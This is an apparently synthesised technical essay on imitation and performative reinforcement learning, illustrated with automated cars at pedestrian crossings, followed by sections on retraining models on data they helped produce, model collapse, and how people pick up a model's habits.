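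If the environment responds only to the policy, an exact copy loses nothing, because identical policies produce identical rules. The copy must match the demonstrator's behaviour but need not produce it the same way. Chen, Chen and Li (2024), in *Practical Performative Policy Learning with Strategic Agents*, argue that people respond to the decisions a model would make, not to its parameters. In their example, a college applicant can raise a test score but can't change their age or school, so they only need to know how the admissions rule would treat someone like them at each possible score. By the same reasoning, differences between the copy and the demonstrator that nobody can notice would provoke no response.

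People may also respond to who or what is driving. Suppose pedestrians recognise an automated car by the sensors on its roof, assume that it will stop, and step out half the time. An exact copy of the human driver then passes 20 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 9 crossings without stopping, 5.4 fewer than the human's 14.4, even though its imitation error is zero. The rules depend on the driver's identity *i* as well as the policy, so $P_\pi$ becomes $P_{\pi,i}$.

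More recordings of the same kind won't reveal this loss. A developer could instead record human drivers in cars that look automated, so that the demonstrations come from the environment the imitator will face. Comparing these recordings with ordinary ones would also measure how differently people treat a car that looks automated. That measurement may become outdated, since people may stop treating the car differently once they find that it drives like a person.

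### When copying does better than optimising

A performatively stable policy, the best one for the environment that it produces, can earn less than a performatively optimal one. Mandal and colleagues illustrate this with a single state and two actions. A policy takes action *a* with probability θ and *b* otherwise, and the rewards are

$$r(a)=\tfrac12-\varepsilon\theta,\qquad r(b)=\tfrac12+\varepsilon\theta$$

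so the average reward is ½ + εθ(1 − 2θ). At the crossing, *a* could mean driving on and *b* giving way. Driving on now and then keeps pedestrians alert, which makes giving way less costly, but doing it more often brings more complaints.

Let ε be 0.2. The optimal policy has θ = ¼ and earns 0.525 per step. Under this policy, the reward is 0.45 for *a* and 0.55 for *b*. Someone who observed these rewards and treated them as fixed would always choose *b* and expect to earn 0.55. Once the environment adapted, both actions would yield 0.5. Always choosing *b* is the stable policy, so further retraining would not recover the lost reward.

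An imitator of the optimal policy keeps earning 0.525, even if it has no model of why the demonstrator sometimes chooses the action with the lower reward. A method that treats the demonstrations as imperfect attempts to earn the observed rewards would treat that choice as a mistake and correct it. Small copying errors also do little harm here. With θ = 0.2, the imitator earns 0.53 at first, slightly more than the demonstrator, but 0.524 after the environment adapts.

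This advantage depends on a good demonstrator. A driver who always gives way already follows the stable policy, and a copy of that driver would earn 0.5 too.

### Retraining until the policy settles

Mandal and colleagues study what happens when a developer repeatedly deploys a policy, observes the new environment, and optimises again. The environment must respond smoothly. If *d* and *d*′ are the occupancy measures of two policies, they require

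$$\|r_d-r_{d'}\|\le\varepsilon_r\|d-d'\|,\qquad \|P_d-P_{d'}\|\le\varepsilon_p\|d-d'\|$$

Even then, a small change in the rewards can make the best policy jump from one action to another. They therefore subtract a penalty from the total reward, and in each round choose the occupancy measure that maximises

$$\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,r_t(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)^2$$

under the current transition rules. The penalty favours policies that spread their visits over many states and actions, and such policies change gradually as the rewards change.

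In the one-state example with a single decision, the penalty makes each new policy $\theta_{t+1}=\tfrac12-(\varepsilon/\lambda)\,\theta_t$, as long as this is not negative. With λ = 0.4, retraining settles at θ = 1/3 and earns 0.522. With λ = 0.1, it alternates forever between θ = 0 and θ = ½, and earns 0.5 at both. A very large λ keeps θ near ½, which also earns 0.5. The penalty happens to help at λ = 0.4 because it favours mixing, and the optimal policy is mixed.

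Mandal and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable policy for the penalised objective if

$$\lambda>\frac{12\,S^{3/2}(2\varepsilon_r+5S\varepsilon_p)}{(1-\gamma)^4}$$

where *S* is the number of states and γ the discount factor. If λ is twice this minimum and γ is 0.9, about 31 rounds bring the occupancy measure within 0.01 of the stable one. But with ten states and both sensitivities at 0.001, λ must exceed 197,000. If rewards are at most 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10, so a penalty this strong would swamp it. They also bound how far the result can be from the true optimum, and the bound shrinks to zero as the sensitivities do.

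One experiment tested retraining in a grid world in which one agent steers a shared figure towards a goal and a second agent can override each move. The second agent responds to the first one's policy, and a parameter β controls how abruptly it does so. With λ = 1, retraining failed to settle when β was 200. With β = 10, it settled only if λ was large enough, and a larger λ made it settle faster. The theorem's condition is therefore stricter than this task requires. The experiment measured whether the policy stopped changing, not how well it performed.

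### Slow and abrupt responses

Pedestrians change their habits gradually. Suppose in the crossing example the share of pedestrians who step out moves half the remaining distance towards 50 per cent each month. After one month the share is 35 per cent, and the imitator passes 10.4 crossings per trip without stopping. A trial that ended then would miss half the eventual loss from adaptation.

In *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024) let the new rules depend on the previous rules as well as on the policy. They compare retraining every round with waiting several rounds for the environment to adjust. Their method, MDRR (Mixed Delayed Repeated Retraining), also waits, but trains on data from several rounds instead of only the last. In theory, waiting allows a weaker penalty when the environment depends only weakly on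 the current policy. Using the older data reduces the number of samples needed per round when the rules depend strongly on their previous state. In their simulations, MDRR converged faster than the other two methods and found better policies.

Some responses are abrupt, as when pedestrians decide all at once that a car is safe to ignore. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) drops the smoothness condition and allows a mixture of policies. One policy is drawn at random for each run, and the environment responds to that policy. Mandal proves that a simple learning rule always finds a locally stable mixture, meaning that no other policy looks better on average when its advantages in each state are weighted by how often the deployed policies visit that state.

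A locally stable policy can still leave room for a large improvement. In one of Mandal's examples, an agent must survive a series of stages, and one of two actions is safe throughout each run. The safe action is whichever one leaves the deployed policy worse off. Suppose there are ten stages and the unsafe action is fatal 20 per cent of the time. An agent that picks at random survives with probability $0.9^{10}$, or 35 per cent. If each action is safe in half of the runs, an agent that always took the first action in those same environments would survive 55 per cent of the time. A small shift towards the first action would gain nothing, because worse survival in half of the runs would cancel the better survival in the other half.

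To rule out these larger improvements too, Mandal assumes that the transition probabilities stay within $\varepsilon_P$ of some reference. After enough rounds, the remaining gap is then at most $\gamma\varepsilon_P/(1-\gamma)^3$. With γ = 0.9 and $\varepsilon_P$ = 0.01, this bound is 9 out of a maximum total reward of 10, so the guarantee is useful only for very small changes. Mandal also proves that a gap proportional to $\varepsilon_P$ can be unavoidable, but that theorem assumes a limit on how many runs the learner can observe. If the learner fully knows each new environment, the proven minimum gap is proportional to $\varepsilon_P^2$, which is much smaller.

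### Looking for the optimal policy

Stable policies can perform poorly, and two methods from late 2025 aim to find optimal ones. The method in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* makes small random changes to a policy, lets the environment adapt to each version, and moves towards the versions that earned more reward. In the one-state example, a developer who tried θ = 0.1 and θ = 0.2 would earn 0.516 and 0.524 and so would raise θ. Ordinary retraining would lower θ, because *b* gives a higher reward than *a* in both environments.

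The paper proves that the method can get as close as desired to the optimum of an objective that includes a bonus for randomness. The proof requires that the rules and rewards change smoothly with the policy, that every policy visits every state often enough, and that the bonus is strong relative to the environment's response. The number of policies to evaluate grows as $1/\epsilon^4$, where ε is now the permitted error, so halving the error requires about 16 times as many evaluations. Each evaluation has to wait for the environment to adapt. This is feasible in a simulator but not on a street where adaptation takes months.

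Basu and colleagues instead calculate how the environment will respond. Their gradient, the direction in which the policy should change, adds the policy's effect on the rules and rewards to the usual term. At θ = 0.15 in the one-state example, the usual term is 0.47 − 0.53 = −0.06, which favours *b*. Raising θ also changes both rewards, which adds 0.14. The total is 0.08, so θ should rise.

The calculation requires a model of how the rules depend on the policy. Chen and colleagues show one way to learn this model for one-off decisions such as admissions, by training a classifier to predict how people respond to a given set of possible decisions.

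In a grid world, Basu and colleagues' method reached an average return of about 18 over 20 runs, while MDRR and Mandal and colleagues' retraining stayed near zero. These results are better evidence for the method than its theorem is. The paper says the method converges to optimal policies, but in its main special case the guarantee allows a shortfall of $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step, and no policy's total return can exceed that amount.

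### Newcomblike decision processes

Bell and colleagues had already studied rules that depend directly on the policy, in a model they call a Newcomblike decision process. The name comes from a puzzle in which a predictor fills a box only if it expects you to leave a second box behind. In their version, an agent leaves the second box with probability *p*. The average reward is 10*p* for leaving it and 5 + 10*p* for taking it. Taking the second box therefore adds 5 at any given *p*, but the policy's average reward is 5 + 5*p*, which is highest when the agent never takes it. They compare taking the second box to a driving action that lets other drivers cut in without risk.

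A value-based learner estimates the value of each action from experience and increasingly takes the one that looks best. If its estimates become accurate, it can converge only to a ratifiable policy, meaning one that takes only actions that are best given that the agent follows that policy. A policy that is ratifiable in every state is also performatively stable. If the environment's rules and rewards change continuously with the agent's policy, a ratifiable policy always exists, but the learner may not reach it and it may not be optimal.

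The table includes another of their puzzles, Death in Damascus. An agent chooses between two cities, and Death waits in each city with the probability that the agent's policy assigns to going there. The agent earns 10 by avoiding Death and nothing otherwise.

| Problem | Optimal policy | Average reward | Only ratifiable policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Never take the second box | 10 | Always take it | 5 |
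| Death in Damascus | Each city half the time | 5 | The same | 5 |
| One-state example, ε = 0.2 | *a* a quarter of the time | 0.525 | Always *b* | 0.5 |

An exact copy of an optimal demonstrator earns the optimal reward in all three. Further training by trial and error can lower that reward. In Newcomb's problem, a copy that occasionally experiments finds that also taking the second box earns 15 instead of 10. It learns to take both boxes every time, and the reward falls to 5. A copy that never experiments can keep the optimal policy. In the one-state example, avoiding experiments isn't enough, because the optimal policy already uses both actions and the learner sees that one gives a higher reward.

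Copying only the demonstrator's most probable action can be equally harmful. In Death in Damascus, an imitator might estimate that the demonstrator chooses one city 51 per cent of the time and the other 49 per cent. If it always picks the likelier city, it earns nothing. If it draws a city at random with those probabilities, it earns 4.998 on average.

Bell and colleagues simulated learners in a version of rock-paper-scissors where the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning and the opponent chooses actions with the agent's own probabilities. The learners kept switching between actions. The researchers suspect that such learners cannot converge in this game, but have not proved it. When they made one city in Death in Damascus less dangerous, however, learners that reduced their experimentation slowly enough reliably found the optimal mix of actions.

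These processes can represent people who don't respond rationally, which is hard to do with a standard game. Bell and colleagues point out that most people probably don't reason rationally about rare disasters such as car crashes, and that they rely on simplified ideas of what an automated car will do.

### Demonstrations from another environment

No published work appears to combine demonstrations with rules that respond to the imitator. Methods for performative reinforcement learning need observed rewards and repeated deployments, while research on imitation under changed rules treats the change as independent of the imitator. *State-only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020), for example, considers an imitator that learns under weaker gravity than its demonstrator did. *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* (2022) trains one policy on demonstrations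 from several environments, each with fixed rules and its own demonstrator. This training could prepare a car for bolder pedestrians if someone had recorded good driving among them.

The closest theory comes from Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, who let the imitator give up when it no longer knows what to do. The learner has full recordings from one environment, and from the other it has recordings of the same demonstrator that show the states but not the actions. For a deterministic demonstrator, the method works as follows:

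1. Find all the candidate policies that agree with every recorded action, and choose one of them to act.
2. Use the recordings without actions to select a small set of the other candidates as validators.
3. In operation, stop at the first state where any validator would act differently.

With high probability, the resulting policy rarely stops in the original environment and, until it stops in the new one, does almost as well as the demonstrator. The data needed for a given accuracy grows with the total cost that a run can incur, but doesn't depend directly on the length of the task. With a million candidate policies, even a million recordings from each environment only guarantee, with 95 per cent confidence, that the policy stops in at most about 14 per cent of runs in the original environment.

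To use this method at the crossings, a developer would need recordings of human drivers among pedestrians who are used to the imitator. A few human-driven cars in a city full of automated ones could supply these recordings. But a car that stops whenever it is unsure is a new policy, and pedestrians may learn to exploit its stopping too. The guarantee covers an environment that has already changed, but not any further change the stopping causes.

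DAgger can be extended further, although no paper appears to have stated the result. Its proof allows the states to come from a different distribution in every round, so it still works if people adapt to each new policy before the demonstrator labels that round's states. At least one of the policies will then have a low rate of disagreement with the demonstrator in the environment that the policy itself has produced. This bounds the second difference in

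$$V^{\pi_D}_{\pi_D}-V^{\pi_I}_{\pi_I}=\big(V^{\pi_D}_{\pi_D}-V^{\pi_D}_{\pi_I}\big)+\big(V^{\pi_D}_{\pi_I}-V^{\pi_I}_{\pi_I}\big)$$

A human driver among pedestrians who are used to the imitator would pass 9 of the 20 crossings without stopping. Of the imitator's shortfall of 6.4 crossings, 5.4 are therefore due to the change in pedestrians' behavior and 1.0 to the difference between the imitator's driving and the human's. DAgger reduces the 1.0 by training the imitator to act as the human would among bold pedestrians. If pedestrians respond only to how the car drives, the 5.4 also falls as the imitator's driving comes to match the human's in every situation they react to. If they step out because they can see that the car is automated, the 5.4 remains however many corrections the demonstrator makes.

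## A model retrained on data it helped to produce

The human drivers at the crossings kept their habits even after pedestrians had adapted to automated cars. A developer who retrains the cars every year on the latest driving logs can't assume the demonstrators' habits will stay the same. Some of the logs come from last year's imitator, and people who share the road with it may have picked up its habits. As a result, the demonstrations change even if the environment's rules don't.

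Language models have the same problem on a larger scale. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24 per cent of crawlable web pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited, and that this share was rising by 8.1 percentage points a year. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* puts the share lower, at 9 per cent of English-language pages in June 2026. Pew counted the pages that a detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues combined detectors and corrected for their errors. Visokay and colleagues found the lowest share, 11.6 per cent, on the web's most central sites, so a developer who favours well-known sites will collect less model-written text.

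### When part of the record is model-written

Suppose human drivers let a joining car in 30 per cent of the time, and the first imitator does so 50 per cent of the time. If 90 per cent of next year's log comes from the imitator, the rate in that log will be 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 50 = 48 per cent. An imitator that fits the log perfectly will also let cars in 48 per cent of the time. If it supplies 90 per cent of the following year's log, the rate there will be 46.2 per cent.

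In general, let λ be the model-written share and $\pi_t$ the policy after *t* rounds of retraining. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, maximum-likelihood training reproduces the action probabilities in the log, so

$$\pi_{t+1}=(1-\lambda)\,\pi_D+\lambda\,\pi_t\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \pi_{t+1}-\pi_D=\lambda\,(\pi_t-\pi_D)$$

Each round multiplies the error by λ, the model-written share of the data. With λ = 0.9, about 35 per cent of the error remains after ten rounds, and the imitator lets cars in 37 per cent of the time. After 44 rounds, 1 per cent of the error remains. If λ is 1, the policy never changes.

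Hardt proves that the error still goes to zero if the human share shrinks towards zero, as long as the shares add up to infinity. If the shares are ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the error after *t* rounds is 1/(*t* + 1) of its initial value. If they are ¼, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error only falls towards half its initial value.

Developers often keep their old data as well. Suppose each round adds *r* human records and *g* model-written ones to a pool that already matches the current policy. The model-written records then change nothing, and the human ones are a smaller part of the pool each time. If $N_{t+1}$ is the pool's new size, each round multiplies the error by $1-r/N_{t+1}$, and Hardt shows that the error falls roughly as

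$$t^{-r/(r+g)}$$

With a human share of 10 per cent, this is $t^{-0.1}$. If the first pool is as large as each later addition, 81 per cent of the error remains after ten rounds, and reducing it to 35 per cent takes more than 50,000 rounds. Each halving of the error takes about 1,000 times as many rounds.

Pooling is slow here because the data in the starting pool is wrong and the developer never removes it. If that pool contained only human driving, there would be no error to correct. The result also assumes that every batch covers the same mix of situations.

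### When only the situations change

Retraining can also change which situations enter the log while people respond to each one as before. In theory this does no harm. Training minimises

$$\sum_x d_t(x)\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\mid x\big]$$

where $d_t(x)$ is how often situation *x* occurs, *y* is the demonstrator's action and *f*(*x*) is the model's prediction. A model that can choose each *f*(*x*) separately has the same best choice whether *x* makes up 1 per cent of the log or 50, so the frequencies drop out.

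Suppose drivers leave a gap of 20 metres in town and 50 on the motorway. A flexible model learns both distances from any log that includes both kinds of road. A model that can represent only one distance learns the average, which is 26 metres if a fifth of the log comes from motorways and 35 if half of it does. Its policy therefore changes with the mix of roads in the log, even if drivers behave as before, and this may alter where the car goes next.

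The argument also fails if a situation no longer appears in the log. If the imitator handles motorways so badly that its owners stop using it there, $d_t(x)$ is zero for motorways and every motorway policy fits the data equally well. Finite data cause a milder form of this problem, because three examples of a situation constrain the policy only slightly more than none.

### Drivers who copy the car

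People may also adjust their own driving to the imitator's. Hardt studies this kind of effect, where a prediction influences the outcome. For example, a video platform promotes the videos it expects people to watch longest, which makes people watch them for longer. In Hardt's setup, the average outcome is a stable signal that doesn't depend on the model, plus β times the prediction.

The application to imitation here is original and not part of Hardt's paper. Let $a_t$ be the following distance that the imitator keeps in round *t*, and suppose that the human drivers around it keep $c+\beta a_t$ metres on average. If the developer trains the next imitator on those drivers with squared error, it learns their average:

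$$a_{t+1}=c+\beta a_t$$

Let the fixed part *c* be 10 metres and β be 0.6. If the first imitator keeps 20 metres, drivers keep 22, so the next imitator keeps 22 and drivers keep 23.2. The distance settles at 10/(1 − 0.6) = 25 metres, where the imitator and the drivers match. This point is performatively stable, but the match is not evidence that 25 metres is safe.

If β is 1.2, the distances are 20, 34, 50.8 and 71 metres, and each change is 20 per cent larger than the last. Real drivers would stop responding at some point, so a β above 1 can describe only part of the range. If the action is a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to let a car in, the same recursion can apply to the log-odds. With a fixed part of 0.1 and a β of 1.2, an imitator that lets in half of the cars at first will let in 93 per cent after ten rounds.

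People can also respond in the opposite direction. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) describes a field experiment in which people followed more closely and accepted smaller gaps around an automated car. The experimenters attributed this to people exploiting the car's defensive driving. If a longer distance from the imitator leads people to keep a shorter one, β is negative. With a fixed part of 30 metres and a β of −0.5, the distance goes from 24 metres to 18, then 21, then 19.5, and eventually settles at 20.

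Existing studies do not give a value for β. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) cites simulator studies in which people adjusted their following distance beside platoons of closely spaced vehicles. It notes that such studies usually compare roads with and without automated vehicles. To estimate β, researchers would have to vary the distance the automated vehicles keep.

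### A penalty, and what it recovers

One way to stop the divergence is to penalise large predictions. If training minimises squared error plus δ times the square of the prediction, the recursion and its settling point become

$$a_{t+1}=\frac{c+\beta a_t}{1+\delta},\qquad a_\infty=\frac{c}{1+\delta-\beta}$$

and the distance settles whenever β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. For β = 1.2 and δ = 0.5, it settles at 10/0.3 = 33.3 metres.

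When the imitator keeps 33.3 metres, the people around it keep 10 + 1.2 × 33.3 = 50, so the imitator is always a third short of the behaviour it is copying. This is not a stable point of the original problem, because if the developer removed the penalty, the next imitator would keep 50 metres and the divergence would resume.

The discrepancy doesn't matter for Hardt's purposes. Suppose the fixed part is 10 metres in town and 20 on the motorway. With the same β and δ, the imitator settles at 33.3 and 66.7 metres, which preserves the ratio of 1 to 2. By the theorem, retraining recovers the direction of the stable signal, meaning its values up to a common scale. That is enough for a platform that only ranks videos, since doubling every predicted watch time leaves the ranking unchanged. But a car has to choose an actual distance, which the ratio doesn't determine, since 10 and 20 metres have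 the same ratio as 100 and 200.

Hardt's other remedy, rescaling the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round, also recovers the direction. It works for any positive β but discards the scale. If a click depends 90 per cent on a video's display position and 10 per cent on its quality, the tangent of half the angle between the predictions and the quality signal shrinks by at least 10 per cent a round. If the only prediction were a single following distance, rescaling would leave no information.

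Even the direction of the difference between situations can be wrong if people respond more strongly in some than in others. Suppose the fixed part is 10 metres in town with a β of 0.8, and 20 metres on the motorway with a β of 0.5. Without a penalty, the imitator settles at 50 metres in town and 40 on the motorway, which reverses the order of the fixed parts.

### Who is responding to whom?

The developer can recover the magnitude if the response is exactly linear and constant over time. Hardt shows that two rounds of retraining are then enough. If the imitator's distances are 20, 22 and 23.2 metres, the second change is 0.6 times the first, so β is 0.6. The fixed part is 22 − 0.6 × 20 = 10, so the developer can go straight to the stable point, 10 / (1 − 0.6) = 25 metres. The method also recovers β when retraining diverges, but there is then no useful stable point to go to.

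The calculation is sensitive to small changes in the fixed part. Suppose bad weather raises the fixed part from 10 to 11 metres before the second round. The distances are then 20, 22 and 24.2, and the calculation gives a β of 1.1 and a fixed part of zero. The developer would expect retraining to diverge, although the true β is still 0.6.

The same three distances have another explanation. Suppose human drivers ignore the imitator and always keep 25 metres, but 60 per cent of the log comes from the imitator. The log's average is then 0.4 × 25 + 0.6*a* = 10 + 0.6*a*, as before. In the earlier case, people keep 10 metres plus whatever they copy from the imitator. The developer can't tell the two cases apart from the averages alone, and needs to know who was driving in each recording.

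If a share λ of the log comes from the imitator and people also respond to it with strength β, each round multiplies the difference between the distance and its settling point by λ + (1 − λ)β. With λ = 0.9 and β = 0.6, this is 0.96. The distance still settles at 25 metres, but the difference shrinks by only 4 per cent a round. With β = 1.2, the difference grows by 2 per cent a round, compared with 20 per cent if the log contained none of the imitator's driving, so a developer could mistake a diverging process for a stable one. Removing the imitator's driving from the log would make the divergence visible but wouldn't stop people from copying the car.

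### Model collapse

In 2024, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues reported that indiscriminate training on model-generated content causes irreversible defects, in which the tails of the original distribution disappear. They called this model collapse. In the recursion for mixed logs, a policy trained entirely on its own output does not change, but that recursion assumes unlimited data. With finite data, rare cases can be lost.

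Suppose one human decision in 1,000 is a swerve to avoid an animal. The first imitator trains on a log of 1,000 human decisions, and each later one trains on a log of 1,000 decisions by its predecessor. The first log has a 37 per cent chance of containing no swerve. If it contains none, an imitator that copies the log's frequencies will never swerve, and neither will its successors. By the tenth log, the chance that the swerve has disappeared is 84 per cent. The average over many such chains is still one swerve in 1,000 decisions, because in the few chains where swerves remain, they are about six times as frequent as in human driving.

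Fresh human data make the loss temporary. If 100 of the 1,000 decisions in each round come from people, a lost swerve comes back after about ten rounds on average.

Reusing the original human data also helps. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, study models that train in each round on a mixture of the original data and the latest model's output. In their bound, the error that each generation adds is multiplied by

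$$\frac{1-(1-\rho)^i}{\rho}$$

where ρ is the share of original data and *i* the number of generations. As ρ approaches zero, this factor approaches *i*, so errors add up without limit. With a share of 10 per cent, it is 6.5 after ten generations and never exceeds 10. The guarantee also requires that small changes to the original data have only small effects on the output many generations later.

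This is a reason to keep old data, even though pooling slows the correction of errors. Starting the pool with good human recordings preserves rare cases that later models would lose, although the mistakes of a bad imitator are also preserved if the pool starts with its output.

*Context Collapse* (2026) reviews a less reassuring proof that even 0.1 per cent of synthetic data can halt the improvement that more training data would normally bring. It also reviews an objection that many predictions of catastrophic collapse rely on unrealistic training set-ups. The proof's result may differ from that for the mixed logs because of where the synthetic data come from. If they always come from the same old imitator, that imitator's error never shrinks, and more data of the same mixture will reproduce it. If they come from the latest imitator, the error shrinks with each round.

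### How fast models degrade in experiments

Some of the most dramatic experimental results may be caused by reusing a random seed, the number that determines a program's random draws. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) trained small language models on their own text for three generations, with no human text after the start. They measured diversity by the share of four-word sequences that were unique. For one model, this share fell from 0.98 to 0.15 when every generation used the same seed, but only to 0.95 when the seed changed with each generation.

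The software that generated the text used the same random draws for every request in a batch. Those draws favoured certain words at certain positions, whatever the prompt. Training on the output made these words more likely, and the same draws in the next generation favoured them again. By the third generation, a single phrase appeared in 99 to 100 per cent of the samples from the models that collapsed fastest.

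Seven models lost diversity quickly with the repeated seed, ending with diversity scores between 0.045 and 0.38. With a separate seed for each request, all seven stayed at or above 0.98. Liu and Han found signs of the same fault in the released data of a peer-reviewed study of model collapse. Even with separate seeds, five of the eight models they studied drifted slowly and three became incoherent within three generations, although their diversity scores stayed high.

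Retraining can also damage some skills in ways that average scores hide. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) compared a language model's skills on school mathematics problems before and after training on accumulated synthetic data. The paper suggests that such training reinforces skills that are already strong and degrades weakly supported ones. For an imitator that drives, this would mean testing swerves and other rare manoeuvres separately from ordinary driving.

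Model-written data may also come from other developers' models. In *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026) analyse groups of models that train on one another's output, each with its own source of real data. Whether such a group stabilises depends on how much synthetic data each model uses and which models supply it. Their analysis and experiments indicate that this exchange makes the models more alike, so one imitator's logs are not an independent check on another imitator in the group.

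### Do people pick up a model's habits?

Model-like text may become more common because people are using the model, even if their own writing has not changed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which some researchers received AI feedback on their work. Among authors whose earlier writing showed little sign of AI use, a detector later estimated that models had written 15.0 per cent of the abstract text in the feedback group and 14.2 per cent in the control group. The feedback slightly raised the model-written share λ, but the result gives no information about β.

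Similarly, Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar but losing the identity* (2026) summarises an analysis of more than 880,000 texts in which variation in writing style dropped sharply when ChatGPT appeared. Some of those texts were probably written or edited with a model.

Unscripted speech is better evidence, because nobody can paste a model's words into a conversation. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues analysed 737,083 hours of conversational podcasts for *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024, since updated). They compared how often people said words that ChatGPT favours with a forecast based on other words whose use had followed a similar path before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, people on science and technology podcasts used "delve" about 44 per cent more than forecast. Of the 36 words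 that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common.

Use of "delve" later fell to 15 per cent below the forecast. By then newer models had arrived and people recognised the word as a sign of AI writing. This reversal does not fit a constant β, since people who notice a habit may start to avoid it.

Other studies suggest modest effects. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found a moderate rise in AI-associated words in unscripted speech, but could not definitively attribute it to language models. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found changes in just over a thousand words in scientific papers, out of a vocabulary of tens of millions.

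Yakura and colleagues also isolated the effect of the model in an experiment. They had 496 people play a picture game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent.

These figures allow a rough calculation, which is not in the study. If people say "mug" 23 per cent of the time after a chatbot that always says "cup", and 58 per cent after one that always says "mug", the fixed part is 0.23 and β is 0.35. A chatbot that started by always saying "mug" and was repeatedly retrained on its listeners' word choices would say it 58 per cent of the time after the first round, then 43, then 38, and settle at about 35. Because β is well below 1, an arbitrary habit would fade. But this β comes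 from a few minutes with one chatbot, and years of exposure could produce a different one.

### Preferences that change with the model

People also influence training by choosing which outputs to keep. As with the card games in which a model trained only on its wins, this selection makes the loop more than imitation. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, a paper from October 2026, let the preferences behind the choices change too:

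1. The current model generates several candidates.
2. A user picks one. The better a candidate matches the user's preferences, the more likely the user is to pick it.
3. The developer trains the next model on the chosen outputs, possibly mixed with a fixed set of reference data.
4. The user's preferences move a little towards the new model's average output.

Without reference data, repeated selection favours whatever users like most, as it favoured winning moves in the card games. Here users also come to like an output more as it becomes more common, which strengthens the effect.

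Wei and colleagues prove that, without reference data, an output with a large enough initial advantage takes over completely, provided no other output has the same features. They tested this with an image generator. When users initially preferred planes, the share of planes rose from about 10 per cent to more than 95 per cent in 20 rounds. Cats took over when users initially preferred cats.

The main experiment provides little evidence about changing preferences, however. Preferences moved only 1 per cent of the way towards the model's output in each round, so after 20 rounds the initial preference still had 82 per cent of the weight. Selection alone would probably have produced the same result. Tests with other rates of change also led to lock-in.

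When reference data made up 90 per cent of each training set, the mix of images stayed close to even, whichever preference users started with. The theory also predicts a single outcome when there is enough reference data, but at the experiment's settings it guarantees this only if the model-generated share is below about one in ten billion. For fixed preferences, a proof in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) requires reference data to make up only slightly more than half of the total when users choose between two candidates.

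The choice of reference data matters as well as the amount. Wei and colleagues set a target for frogs, horses, ships and trucks to each make up at least 8 per cent of the images, and assumed that pictures of these were expensive to collect. An even mix of reference images missed the target for all four when it made up half of the training data, but met it at 80 per cent. A mix chosen by their algorithm met the target with 33 per cent reference data, at about two-thirds the cost of the even mix at 80 per cent.

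A developer of driving policies could use the same idea to decide which human demonstrations to keep recording. Ordinary motorway driving is cheap to record, and later logs will contain plenty of it. Swerves and other rare manoeuvres cost more to record, but they are the ones a policy is most likely to lose when it is retrained.
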